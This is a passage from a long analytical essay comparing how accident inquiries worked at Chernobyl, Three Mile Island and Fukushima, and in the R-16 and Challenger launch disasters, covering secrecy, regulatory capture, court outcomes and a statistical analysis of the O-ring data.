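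The reappraisal inside the Soviet Union began in 1989. Shteynberg, who as chief engineer had restarted Chernobyl's surviving reactors, had since joined the nuclear regulator. He told its chairman that the published account was wrong, and the chairman put him in charge of a commission. The design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the plant's data and logs, but the deputy head of the Supreme Court let the commission use the evidence from the criminal case. That evidence was so radioactive that the court kept it in a separate room. Several institutes under Slavsky's old ministry helped with calculations.

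The commission's 1991 report concluded that the design did not meet the safety rules of its day. A second Soviet group gave what Shteynberg regards as essentially the same causes. Shteynberg might be suspected of favouring the operators because he had worked at Chernobyl, but the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute both signed the second group's report. The institutes had accepted the facts, although their report still described the reactor as reliable under its operating rules.

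INSAG published both reports in 1992 as annexes to its revised account, INSAG-7. In it the IAEA withdrew or weakened most of the specific charges against the operators:

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW was forbidden. | No such rule existed at the time. |
| Switching off the emergency cooling broke the rules. | The chief engineer could permit it and had done so. It did not affect the accident. |
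| Blocking the automatic turbine shutdown removed a safeguard that would have saved the reactor. | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner. |
| Operator error made the power collapse to 30 MW. | The cause is unknown, and equipment may have failed. |
| Operators disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums. | They left one of its two settings unchanged when they should have reset it, but protection still worked. |
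| The operators let the reactivity margin fall too low. | They did, and it mattered more than INSAG had realised. |

INSAG wrote that its first report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the rod fault. It did not withdraw that report, however, and still held that the staff should have stopped when the test went wrong instead of changing the plan on the spot. It also still criticized the safety culture, a term it had coined in 1986, but now faulted the designers and regulators as well as the plant.

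### Dyatlov's objection

Dyatlov left prison in October 1990 because of ill health. In a 1995 article for NEI, he accepted the facts in INSAG-7's annexes but attacked the report's conclusions. INSAG had called the emergency shutdown perhaps "the decisive contributory factor" in the explosion. Dyatlov replied that the shutdown itself caused the explosion, and that the operators had pressed the button calmly because their work was finished. He thought INSAG could not admit this without disowning its first report.

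He also tried to work out how much the operators' main violation had mattered. The rules allowed a margin of 15 rods and the margin had fallen to 8, so he held the staff responsible for 7. According to a Russian study he cited, a change of 25 rods alters the steam effect by 0.5% of reactivity. Seven rods would therefore add

0.5% × 7/25 = 0.14%,

compared with the 2.5 to 3% that was already there, or about a twentieth more. This is a good answer to the claim that the operators created the dangerous steam effect. But it leaves out what the margin did to the shutdown system, which by the Shteynberg commission's figures still reduced reactivity at 15 rods and increased it at 7. Dyatlov could reply that no acceptable reactor has a shutdown system like that, and that the staff had no instrument showing the margin as it fell.

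His point about the planned power level is stronger. He had chosen 700 MW when he wrote the test programme because he expected to check some steam valves that needed that much power, not because it was a safety limit. A narrower version of INSAG's criticism still holds, which is that the reactor was behaving in ways the staff had not planned for and they went ahead without asking anyone.

### Did secrecy make the accident inevitable?

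Shlyakhter and Wilson argue that bad design, management and communication together made the accident inevitable, and that secrecy was behind much of this. They point out that when an organisation hides its accidents, everyone else can learn only from their own accidents.

An important part of this argument applies to Chernobyl, where the design institutes knew that the rods could raise the power and control-room operators had seen the symptoms. Dyatlov writes that operators had sometimes noticed alarms for high and fast-rising power just after an emergency shutdown, and had dismissed them as false because they could not explain them. An engineer who knew about the 1983 rod tests might well have recognised the cause. Operators who understood that a low margin made the shutdown button dangerous would also have had a strong reason to stop the reactor earlier.

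But secrecy does not explain why the designers, who did know, failed to act. Shteynberg attributes their failure to money. The government wanted nuclear power to free Siberian oil and gas for export, and the RBMK was the reactor that Soviet factories could easily supply. Secrecy probably made this choice easier by sparing the designers outside criticism.

Gorbachev told the Politburo that the accident would not have happened if the leadership had received correct information in time. He accepted expensive repairs once he heard about the faults, but a reactor had already exploded by then, so his decision is weak evidence of how he would have treated an earlier, private warning that required similar spending. The leadership had also disregarded a public warning that nobody had hidden from it. In 1979 Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, objected in the party's own journal to building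 nuclear plants near cities, though he did not raise the problem with the control rods. Officials dismissed him as incompetent and humiliated him in front of foreign journalists.

"Inevitable" is too strong a word for the accident. RBMKs had been running for about thirteen years before one exploded, which is consistent with either a high or a moderate risk. Ryzhkov and Dolgikh used similar language in July 1986, but they too were speaking after the accident.

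### What an internal report is worth as evidence

Different parts of the truth came out at very different times:

| Fact | When officials knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| There had been an accident. | 26 April 1986 | 28 April 1986 |
| Steam could speed up the reaction. | Before the accident | August 1986, abroad |
| Inserting the rods could raise the power. | 1983 | 1987 |
| The design had broken the safety rules of its day. | Before the accident | 1991–92 |
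| The Politburo had heard about the rod fault. | July 1986 | 2000 |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dates the Soviet admission of design faults to 1992. That is therefore too late for the steam effect and the rods, but about right for the full account. The disclosure lag, measured to the full account, was five to six years. The government commission was internal. Shteynberg's commission was closer to a public inquiry because it published its findings and did not answer to the designers, although the regulator it worked for had grown out of a unit in the ministry that developed the RBMK.

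A government can publish a different account even after its own internal commission has learned the truth, so a public report that suits the government is weak evidence of what happened or of what the state knew. Suppose a government would blame the operators in 95% of the accidents they caused and in 90% of those caused by a bad design. If a reader thinks the two causes are equally likely and then learns that the government blamed the operators, the reader should raise the probability that they were at fault only from 50% to 51%.

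Expensive repairs and admissions that hurt the government deserve more weight. The Soviet report's list of changes to the other RBMKs was better evidence of the cause than its account of the accident, because there would have been little reason to redesign the control rods if the operators had been the only problem.

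## What public inquiries found at Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Outside commissions with access to sworn testimony and company records investigated the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. They reported seven and sixteen months after the accidents, respectively, while Soviet officials took more than five years to publish a full account of why Chernobyl exploded. Both commissions found that people in the industry had known of the danger beforehand and that the regulator had been too close to the companies it supervised.

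### A stuck valve at Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised-water reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. Its cooling water was under such high pressure that it normally could not boil. A tank called the pressuriser, partly full of steam, controlled the pressure and had a relief valve at the top.

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel was still giving off heat and needed cooling. The relief valve opened as pressure rose, then failed to close when pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

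The water gauge at Three Mile Island also misled the operators. As the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge there read high while the core was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so when emergency pumps started automatically, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The upper part of the core boiled dry. *The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if they had left the pumps on.

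Because nobody could yet look inside the reactor, the commission could only cite an estimate that between zero and a few tons of fuel might have melted. Engineers who reached the core in the 1980s found that nearly half of it had melted and that roughly 20 tons had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel without breaching it.

Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, along with at least 2.4 million curies of noble gases, which disperse quickly and do not build up in the body. The containment building did much to limit the release, withstanding a pressure rise of 28 pounds per square inch when hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside it that day. Water also trapped iodine. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found 10.6 million curies of iodine dissolved in the water inside the containment, about 300 times as much as in the air there. Most of the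 radioactivity that escaped bypassed the containment through pipes that carried reactor water to another building.

Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020) give an average dose of about 0.01 millisieverts for the 2 million people living near Three Mile Island. Their collective dose was therefore 20 person-sieverts, for which the linear model predicts one cancer death at a risk of 5% per sievert. The Kemeny Commission used an example of 0.7 deaths, which means about an even chance that nobody would die. About 325,000 of the same people would eventually die of cancer even without the accident.

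### What the Kemeny Commission could do and what it found

President Jimmy Carter set up a commission of inquiry two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, chaired it. Its twelve members included a professor of nuclear engineering, a trade union president and a resident of the nearest town, and none could be a full-time official of the federal executive branch. In May 1979 Congress gave the commission power to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. The commission held 12 days of public hearings, its staff took more than 150 depositions, and it reported on 30 October 1979.

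Other investigators had already blamed the operators. The commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but also asked why trained people had done so. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The operators' training had not covered two independent failures at once, because a company applying for a licence had to analyse only single failures.

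The commission on Three Mile Island found sloppy work at Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant. A supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The company's rules required operators to close the block valve, which could stop a leak through the relief valve, if the pipe beyond the relief valve grew hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been hotter than that for weeks, but the block valve was still open.

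The findings on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were just as critical. Congress had split it from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate regulation from promotion, but some of its senior officials still saw their job partly as helping the industry to grow. Its strictest rules applied only to "safety-related" equipment. Neither the relief valve nor the block valve behind it counted as safety-related, because each had the other as a backup. Shortly before the accident, the plant's main inspector had completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

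The commission concluded that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". The case for calling it inevitable is stronger than for Chernobyl, because it did not rest on hindsight alone. A government study in 1974 had estimated the risk of small leaks, and by its figures American reactors had already run long enough for one such accident to be likely. The study was public, but the NRC had made no systematic use of it.

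### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressure fell, the water level shown on the pressuriser gauge rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. They did no serious damage because the reactor was at only 9% power and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

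Several engineers saw what this meant. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the first, Joe Kelly of Babcock & Wilcox, politely suggested that the company tell its customers. The training department sent back a sarcastic reply.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1977 | Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | A colleague replied that the operators had acted correctly. |
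| January 1978 | An NRC official | The NRC did not notify other plants. |
| February 1978 | Bert Dunn, head of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox | The company issued no new instructions. |
| April 1978 | An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority | Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer and did not tell its customers. |
| 1978 to March 1979 | An NRC inspector | After five months without result he went to two of the NRC's commissioners, a week before the accident. |

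Dunn's memo proposed a simple remedy, a short rule that operators should keep the emergency pumps running until either the pressure and temperature were back to normal or another cooling system had been working steadily for ten minutes. According to an internal company memo, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that an error like the one at Davis-Besse would uncover the core if it happened at full power.

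No law or censor kept the Davis-Besse incident from the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC published a notice about it, but filed the notice under "valve malfunction" and did not mention that the Davis-Besse operators had interrupted the cooling. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and the company did not tell its customers. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background sorted the reports from other plants, and the training department spent one two-hour class a year on them.

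The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that, in addition to confusion, manufacturers and plant owners often had a strong financial reason not to report a problem, since reporting it might lead to stricter rules and they could not tell who would have to pay. After the Leningrad accident of 1975, a Soviet ministry kept the real cause from other plants. American engineers were free to share what they knew, but nobody was responsible for making sure it reached the control rooms, so American operators knew little more than their Soviet counterparts. Ending secrecy would therefore not have been enough to prevent this kind of failure.

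Openness made a large difference after the accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission obtained the memos and published an account of them within seven months of the accident, whereas the Leningrad warning took about fifteen years to become public. INSAG had to revise its first report on Chernobyl because the Soviet delegation had withheld evidence. The Kemeny Commission underestimated how much fuel had melted, but its explanation of the accident has needed no comparable revision.

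### Did the American reforms work?

Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five but gave the chairman more power. The NRC stationed inspectors permanently at the plants, tightened operator training and required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. At Three Mile Island, it had previously required plans for only two miles.

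US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. INPO inspects and grades each plant, using teams that include staff from other plants. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and a poor grade can raise a company's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this peer pressure works because an accident at one company's plant would threaten the whole industry. INPO doesn't publish its plant reports, so a system for sharing bad news can evidently work without informing the public, as long as the news reaches people who have the knowledge and a reason to act.

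By the industry's figures, emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, and reactors' output rose from around 60% of their potential to around 90%. These figures are encouraging, but owners also had commercial reasons to want reliable plants, and a plant that rarely shuts down isn't necessarily safe from a rare accident.

No American power reactor has melted since 1979. This is weaker evidence than it looks. American plants had run for slightly more than 400 reactor-years before the accident and have run for roughly 4,500 since. If the risk had never changed and there was one accident in the whole period, the chance that it would fall in the first 400 years is

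400 / (400 + 4,500) = 8%.

That points towards improvement without establishing it, and choosing the accident itself as the dividing line makes the test weaker still.

Davis-Besse later had two more close calls. In June 1985 it lost the water supply to its steam generators. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), a group often critical of the industry, cites an NRC estimate that the core could have been fully uncovered within 41 minutes if the operators had not recovered from an early mistake. Their recovery may be a point in favour of the new training. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that found the damage. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had influenced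 that decision, so the bias that Kemeny's commission described was still present after more than twenty years of reform.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant. The three operating reactors shut down, and diesel generators powered the cooling. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded the basements that held generators, switchgear and batteries. The plant's seawall was 5.1 metres high, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The cores of all three reactors melted over the next few days, and hydrogen exploded in three of the reactor buildings.

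These reactors had containments, but a containment also needs cooling, and without it heat and pressure eventually forced radioactive material out. The releases of iodine show how much depended on whether the barrier held:

| Accident | Radioactive iodine released, in curies | Barrier around the core |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 13 to 17 | A containment that held |
| Windscale | about 49,000 | No containment, but filters on the chimney |
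| Fukushima | 3.2 million | Containments that leaked |
| Chernobyl | 27 million | No full containment |

The last two figures come from Datesman, who adds that only about a fifth of Fukushima's radioactivity landed on Japan, because the wind blew most of it out to sea. The exclusion zone would have been larger if the wind had blown inland for longer.

### What TEPCO knew beforehand

In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts said that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the part off Fukushima. From 2006, TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew that a wave reaching the level of the plant's buildings could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied the panel's forecast to the plant and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division,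 heard this figure in June and decided in July to ask a society of civil engineers to study the method before TEPCO built any defences. The company gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Muto had an argument for waiting, since seismologists disagreed about the forecast and a seawall would have been expensive. But watertight doors, or spare batteries and a generator on higher ground, would have cost much less. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake and belonged to another company, survived because an earlier generation of engineers had insisted on building it almost 15 metres above the sea. Both plants had the same government and regulator, so the difference supports the high-reliability school's view that the organisation matters.

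TEPCO had also deceived the regulator before. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, told the government that TEPCO had hidden cracks in a reactor. Officials passed his name to TEPCO and took two years to make the matter public. TEPCO had falsified inspection records at several reactors since the 1980s. Its president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

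In 2007 TEPCO admitted that an unplanned chain reaction had gone on for about seven hours at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978. It hurt nobody, but TEPCO did not disclose it for more than 28 years, almost as long as the Soviet Union took to disclose the Kyshtym accident, and the plant had no military purpose. One-party states are therefore not the only ones where accidents at civilian sites are hidden, although what TEPCO hid was far less serious than the Banqiao dam failure.

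### The Diet's commission and regulatory capture

Japan's parliament, the Diet, created the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC) in late 2011. The commission could ask the Diet to compel testimony and documents, and it broadcast its hearings. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that it held 900 hours of hearings and had ten members, including a seismologist, two lawyers, a journalist and a local resident. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reports that the commission delivered its findings to the heads of both chambers on 5 July 2012. The government's separate inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, issued its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* on 23 July 2012.

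NAIIC blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and described the relationship between NISA and the company as regulatory capture. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and TEPCO's engineers knew far more than the officials who supervised them. In the early 1990s another safety body had asked power companies to draft the reasons why their plants did not need to prepare for a long blackout. NISA had also learned of measures that American plants adopted after the September 2001 attacks to keep reactors cool without normal power, but it did not pass them on, just as officials had failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse.

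NAIIC found that TEPCO resisted new rules partly because stricter standards would imply that the existing ones were inadequate, which might help people who were suing to close its plants. Independent courts can therefore discourage a company from admitting that its plant needs improvement, even though they can also punish it for carelessness.

### Did the commission let individuals off?

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, wrote in a preface to the English edition of its report that the accident stemmed from Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. He suggested that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have acted the same way. This argument was left out of the Japanese edition, which the commission calls the official one. The commission describes the English edition as a selection for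 foreign readers. Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, objected that blaming the culture excused people who had made particular decisions.

Curtis was right about culture, since Onagawa's engineers were Japanese too and Kemeny's commission had found a similar regulator and similar complacency in Pennsylvania. But his objection also applies to the main report, not just the preface. beSpacific's *Report* reproduces the commission's conclusion that the root causes were organisational and regulatory systems rather than the competence of any individual. This is easier to defend than the cultural explanation, because an executive who faces a certain cost now, an uncertain flood later and a regulator who isn't pressing him will often choose to wait. That explains Muto's decision, but whether he should answer for it was a matter for the courts.

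### What the courts decided

Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens overruled them. In 2019 a court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of professional negligence. The judges held that the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough to oblige the executives to stop the plant. An appeal court agreed in 2023, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals final for Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. The third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died.

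TEPCO has paid large sums in compensation because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable even without negligence. The state has not had to pay damages on the same basis. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that even if the government had ordered defences based on the 2002 forecast, the real tsunami was so much larger that it would probably have flooded the plant anyway.

In July 2022 a Tokyo court ruled for shareholders and ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, then about $97 billion, for failing to act on the warnings. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025, and the shareholders appealed.

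NAIIC called the Fukushima accident foreseeable, but the criminal courts did not think the former TEPCO executives on trial could have foreseen it clearly enough to be guilty. Both findings can be right, because a conviction requires much stronger proof than an inquiry does. The acquittals still count against the view that courts in a democracy deter negligence. Japan imprisoned nobody over the accident, whereas the Soviet Union imprisoned members of Chernobyl's staff, though not the reactor's designers.

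### The evacuation and the new regulator

The Fukushima accident displaced nearly 120,000 people, by Datesman's count. Officials attribute 2,313 deaths to the evacuation, most of them among the elderly, and NAIIC found that at least 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes had died by the end of March 2011. Kemeny's commission had published a warning about the difficulty of evacuating patients in 1979. The NRC had expected to give hospitals near Three Mile Island a few hours' notice, but their administrators said they would need substantially longer to move their patients.

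Japan's government had computer forecasts of where the radioactive plume might go but did not publish them until 23 March, and people who fled the town of Namie spent several days in an area where fallout was heavy. TEPCO did not admit that the cores had melted until May, and its president had told staff to avoid the term "core melt".

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which does not answer to the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The new regulator issued stricter standards in July 2013, and five years later only nine of the country's 54 reactors had met them. From 2021 until the end of 2023, it barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security failures. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it. These decisions cost companies a lot of money, so they are fairly good evidence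 that the regulator is more independent than NISA was.

### Exposure without prevention

| Accident | Earlier warning | Who knew of it | Who investigated | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 | Engineers at the manufacturer and some NRC staff | Kemeny's commission | 7 months |
| Fukushima | TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate in 2008 | TEPCO executives, and NISA from 7 March 2011 | NAIIC and a government committee | 2 months for the meltdowns, 16 months for the full account |

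The democracies did much better than the Soviet Union at exposing the causes of an accident. A free press and rival parties made it hard for the American and Japanese governments to refuse outside inquiries, and officials could not easily control what the inquiries published.

Prevention depended on people whom voters never saw, and neither specific warning seems to have reached an elected leader before the accident. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how a leader with a large coalition would have responded to such a warning. They better fit the account in which voters cannot see prevention, since both countries tolerated a weak regulator for years and reformed it soon after a disaster.

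Published findings help to prevent the next accident only if someone is obliged to act on them. Japanese regulators had access to the Kemeny report for three decades before Fukushima, including its warning that a belief in the safety of nuclear plants had grown into a conviction. Japan is a weak test of electoral competition, because the Liberal Democrats, who strongly supported nuclear power, governed for nearly all of the years from 1955 to 2009. But the United States had two parties that regularly alternated in office, and its regulator had still favoured the industry.

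## Launch disasters under deadline in the Soviet Union and the United States

Soviet and Western reactors differed so much that the effect of the regime is hard to separate from that of the design. Two launch disasters are more comparable. In October 1960 a Soviet R-16 missile exploded on its pad, and in January 1986 the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. Both belonged to state rocket programmes under pressure to fly, and in both, people who knew the vehicle had asked their superiors to wait.

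### The R-16 at Baikonur

The R-16 was an intercontinental missile that Soviet forces could keep at much higher readiness than their existing ones. Its designer, Mikhail Yangel, and the commander of the missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, wanted a successful first flight before 7 November, the anniversary of the 1917 revolution. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened from survivors' accounts and released documents.

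Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October. Safety rules required everyone without a job at the pad to leave, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the test range, could not enforce the rule against his superior. Fuel soon began leaking at more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers accepted. Then a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of membranes, after which the missile could stand fuelled for two days at most. The crew had no procedure for draining it, and a drained missile could not have been used for another attempt. Gerchik later said that his team proposed draining it anyway but that their superiors refused.

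Technicians therefore repaired the missile with its tanks full. On 24 October they ran several tests at once to save time. Witnesses say the Kremlin called Nedelin at least twice to ask when the missile would fly. After another delay he went back to the pad and sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from it, with about 250 people nearby.

A device that switched on the missile's systems in sequence was still in its post-launch position after a test. By the time anyone noticed, the crew had turned on the onboard batteries and opened the second stage's fuel lines, so only one valve kept the self-igniting propellants out of the engine. At 6.45 pm, half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset the device to zero. As the device moved back, it opened the valve, and the second-stage engine fired into the full tanks below. Yangel survived because he had gone outside the pad's boundary for a cigarette.

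The official list names 74 people killed at the pad. Another 16 died of their injuries, and searchers found two more bodies, for a total of 92. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150, but 92 seems the best figure because it starts from a list of names.

### Brezhnev's commission and the air-crash story

Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, arrived the next morning with an internal commission of party and defence officials. In fairly candid findings, the commission blamed the design of the control system and managers who had been too confident in the missile to think their decisions through. Brezhnev told the staff that he would not punish anyone, because the guilty had already been punished. The commission called for more tests and better safety measures, but also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and test flights to resume in November.

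On 26 October Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash and mentioned no other victims. Officials advised the bereaved families to tell the same story. Doctors treating the survivors had to ask several times before the military told them which chemical had poisoned their patients.

The magazine *Ogonyok* published the truth in 1989, more than 28 years after the explosion. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* reports that the news was public in the West by December 1960 and that an American satellite had photographed the damaged pad in November. After that, the air-crash story did more to hide the explosion from Soviet citizens than from the United States.

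### The shuttle's O-rings

The shuttle's booster rockets were stacks of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss of Challenger to one of these joints in the right-hand booster.

The first warning came in 1977, when tests by the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, showed that pressure at ignition bent the joint open. The designers had expected it to close. The second ring could then lose contact with the metal and fail as a backup. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, objected in 1978 and again in 1979, when they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", but NASA kept the design. In December 1982 it formally recognised that the joint had no dependable backup, and three months later it waived its own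 rule requiring one.

The designers had also expected that hot gas would never reach the rings. After the second flight, in 1981, inspectors found a ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches without sealing, and the gas began to erode the ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for the next six flights and for Challenger's last.

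The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group gets an unexpected result, finds a technical reason to accept it, and judges the next result against this new standard. Each step is small and follows the organisation's procedures, so nobody has to lie or knowingly risk lives. Vaughan argued against the common view that NASA's managers had understood the danger and put the schedule first.

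Some of the evidence supports her. Thiokol's engineers had also accepted flights with eroded rings, and in December 1985 Allan McDonald, who later argued hard against the Challenger launch, asked NASA to close its file on the problem. But others never came to see the erosion as normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice-president in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order". His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until the joint was fixed, though he admitted he had not told the right people.

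### The call on the eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted a night well below freezing at the launch site in Florida. The worst leak of hot gas past a ring between booster segments had occurred on the earlier flight with the coldest joint, at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol had since tested how quickly a compressed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F.

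In a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later said that people had quoted this out of context, and that he had been objecting to Thiokol setting a new temperature limit the night before a launch.

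Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and were gone for about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to put on his "management hat". Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended a launch.

Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready, but that night he felt he had to prove it would fail. Nobody could have proved that, since most of the joints on the coldest earlier flight had held.

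The objection never reached the officials in charge of the launch. Soon after the call, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters and, briefly, ice at the launch pad. They did not discuss the O-rings, which Mulloy considered settled at his own level. Aldrich and three other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. NASA headquarters knew about the O-ring erosion from a briefing in August 1985, where it was also told that the shuttle was safe to fly. The Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety officer to the call.

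The launch director said he would have stopped the countdown if he had known. He said this after seven people had died, so it is weaker evidence than a decision made beforehand would be. His claim is plausible, though, because NASA had called off a launch the day before over crosswinds.

Reporters suspected that the White House wanted the shuttle in orbit for President Reagan's State of the Union address that evening, since the crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. The Commission found no outside pressure to launch. The deadline came mostly from NASA's own plan to reach 24 flights a year, so it was less definite than the anniversary Nedelin was trying to meet.

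### What the earlier flights showed about cold

At 31°F, Challenger's joints were 22 degrees colder than any before them. All the earlier launches had fallen within a range of only 28 degrees, from 53 to 81°F. The managers on the call compared only the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. According to *Case study*, a statistics tutorial, the engineers had left out undamaged flights because they thought these held no information about temperature. The Rogers Commission put them back in:

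| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage to the joints between segments |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The sea claimed the boosters from one of the warm flights, which leaves 23 flights with evidence. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven with damage is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 0.4%.

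A change in NASA's leak test might also explain the damage. In 1984 NASA raised the test's air pressure, which blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and all four cold flights came after that change. But the link with cold remains among the 15 later flights. Six of them had damage, including all four cold ones, and the same calculation gives a 1.1% chance of that happening if temperature had no effect. Both figures somewhat exaggerate the evidence, because the Commission chose the temperature that separated cold flights from warm ones after seeing the data.

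The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published the best-known analysis of these launches in 1989. They used logistic regression, which estimates how a probability changes with a factor such as temperature. Simonoff (1999) applied the method to 138 rings, six from each of the 23 flights, of which nine had damage. In his version the chance of damage to a ring at temperature *t*, in degrees Fahrenheit, is

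p = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.085 − 0.1156t)).

| Temperature | Chance of damage to each ring | Expected number damaged out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 81°F | 1.4% | 0.1 |
| 70°F | 4.7% | 0.3 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the data, so it is uncertain. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* gets 99% from another version of the same records. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) discusses an analysis that combined 24 models and gave a range of 33% to 100%. Even 33% is five times the average for the earlier flights.

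*Synthetic Priors* (2026) estimates a 98.8% chance that at least one ring would fail, or 87.3% after allowing for an engineering judgement that the chance was around 80%. Statisticians quantified that judgement only after the accident, so it adds little independent support.

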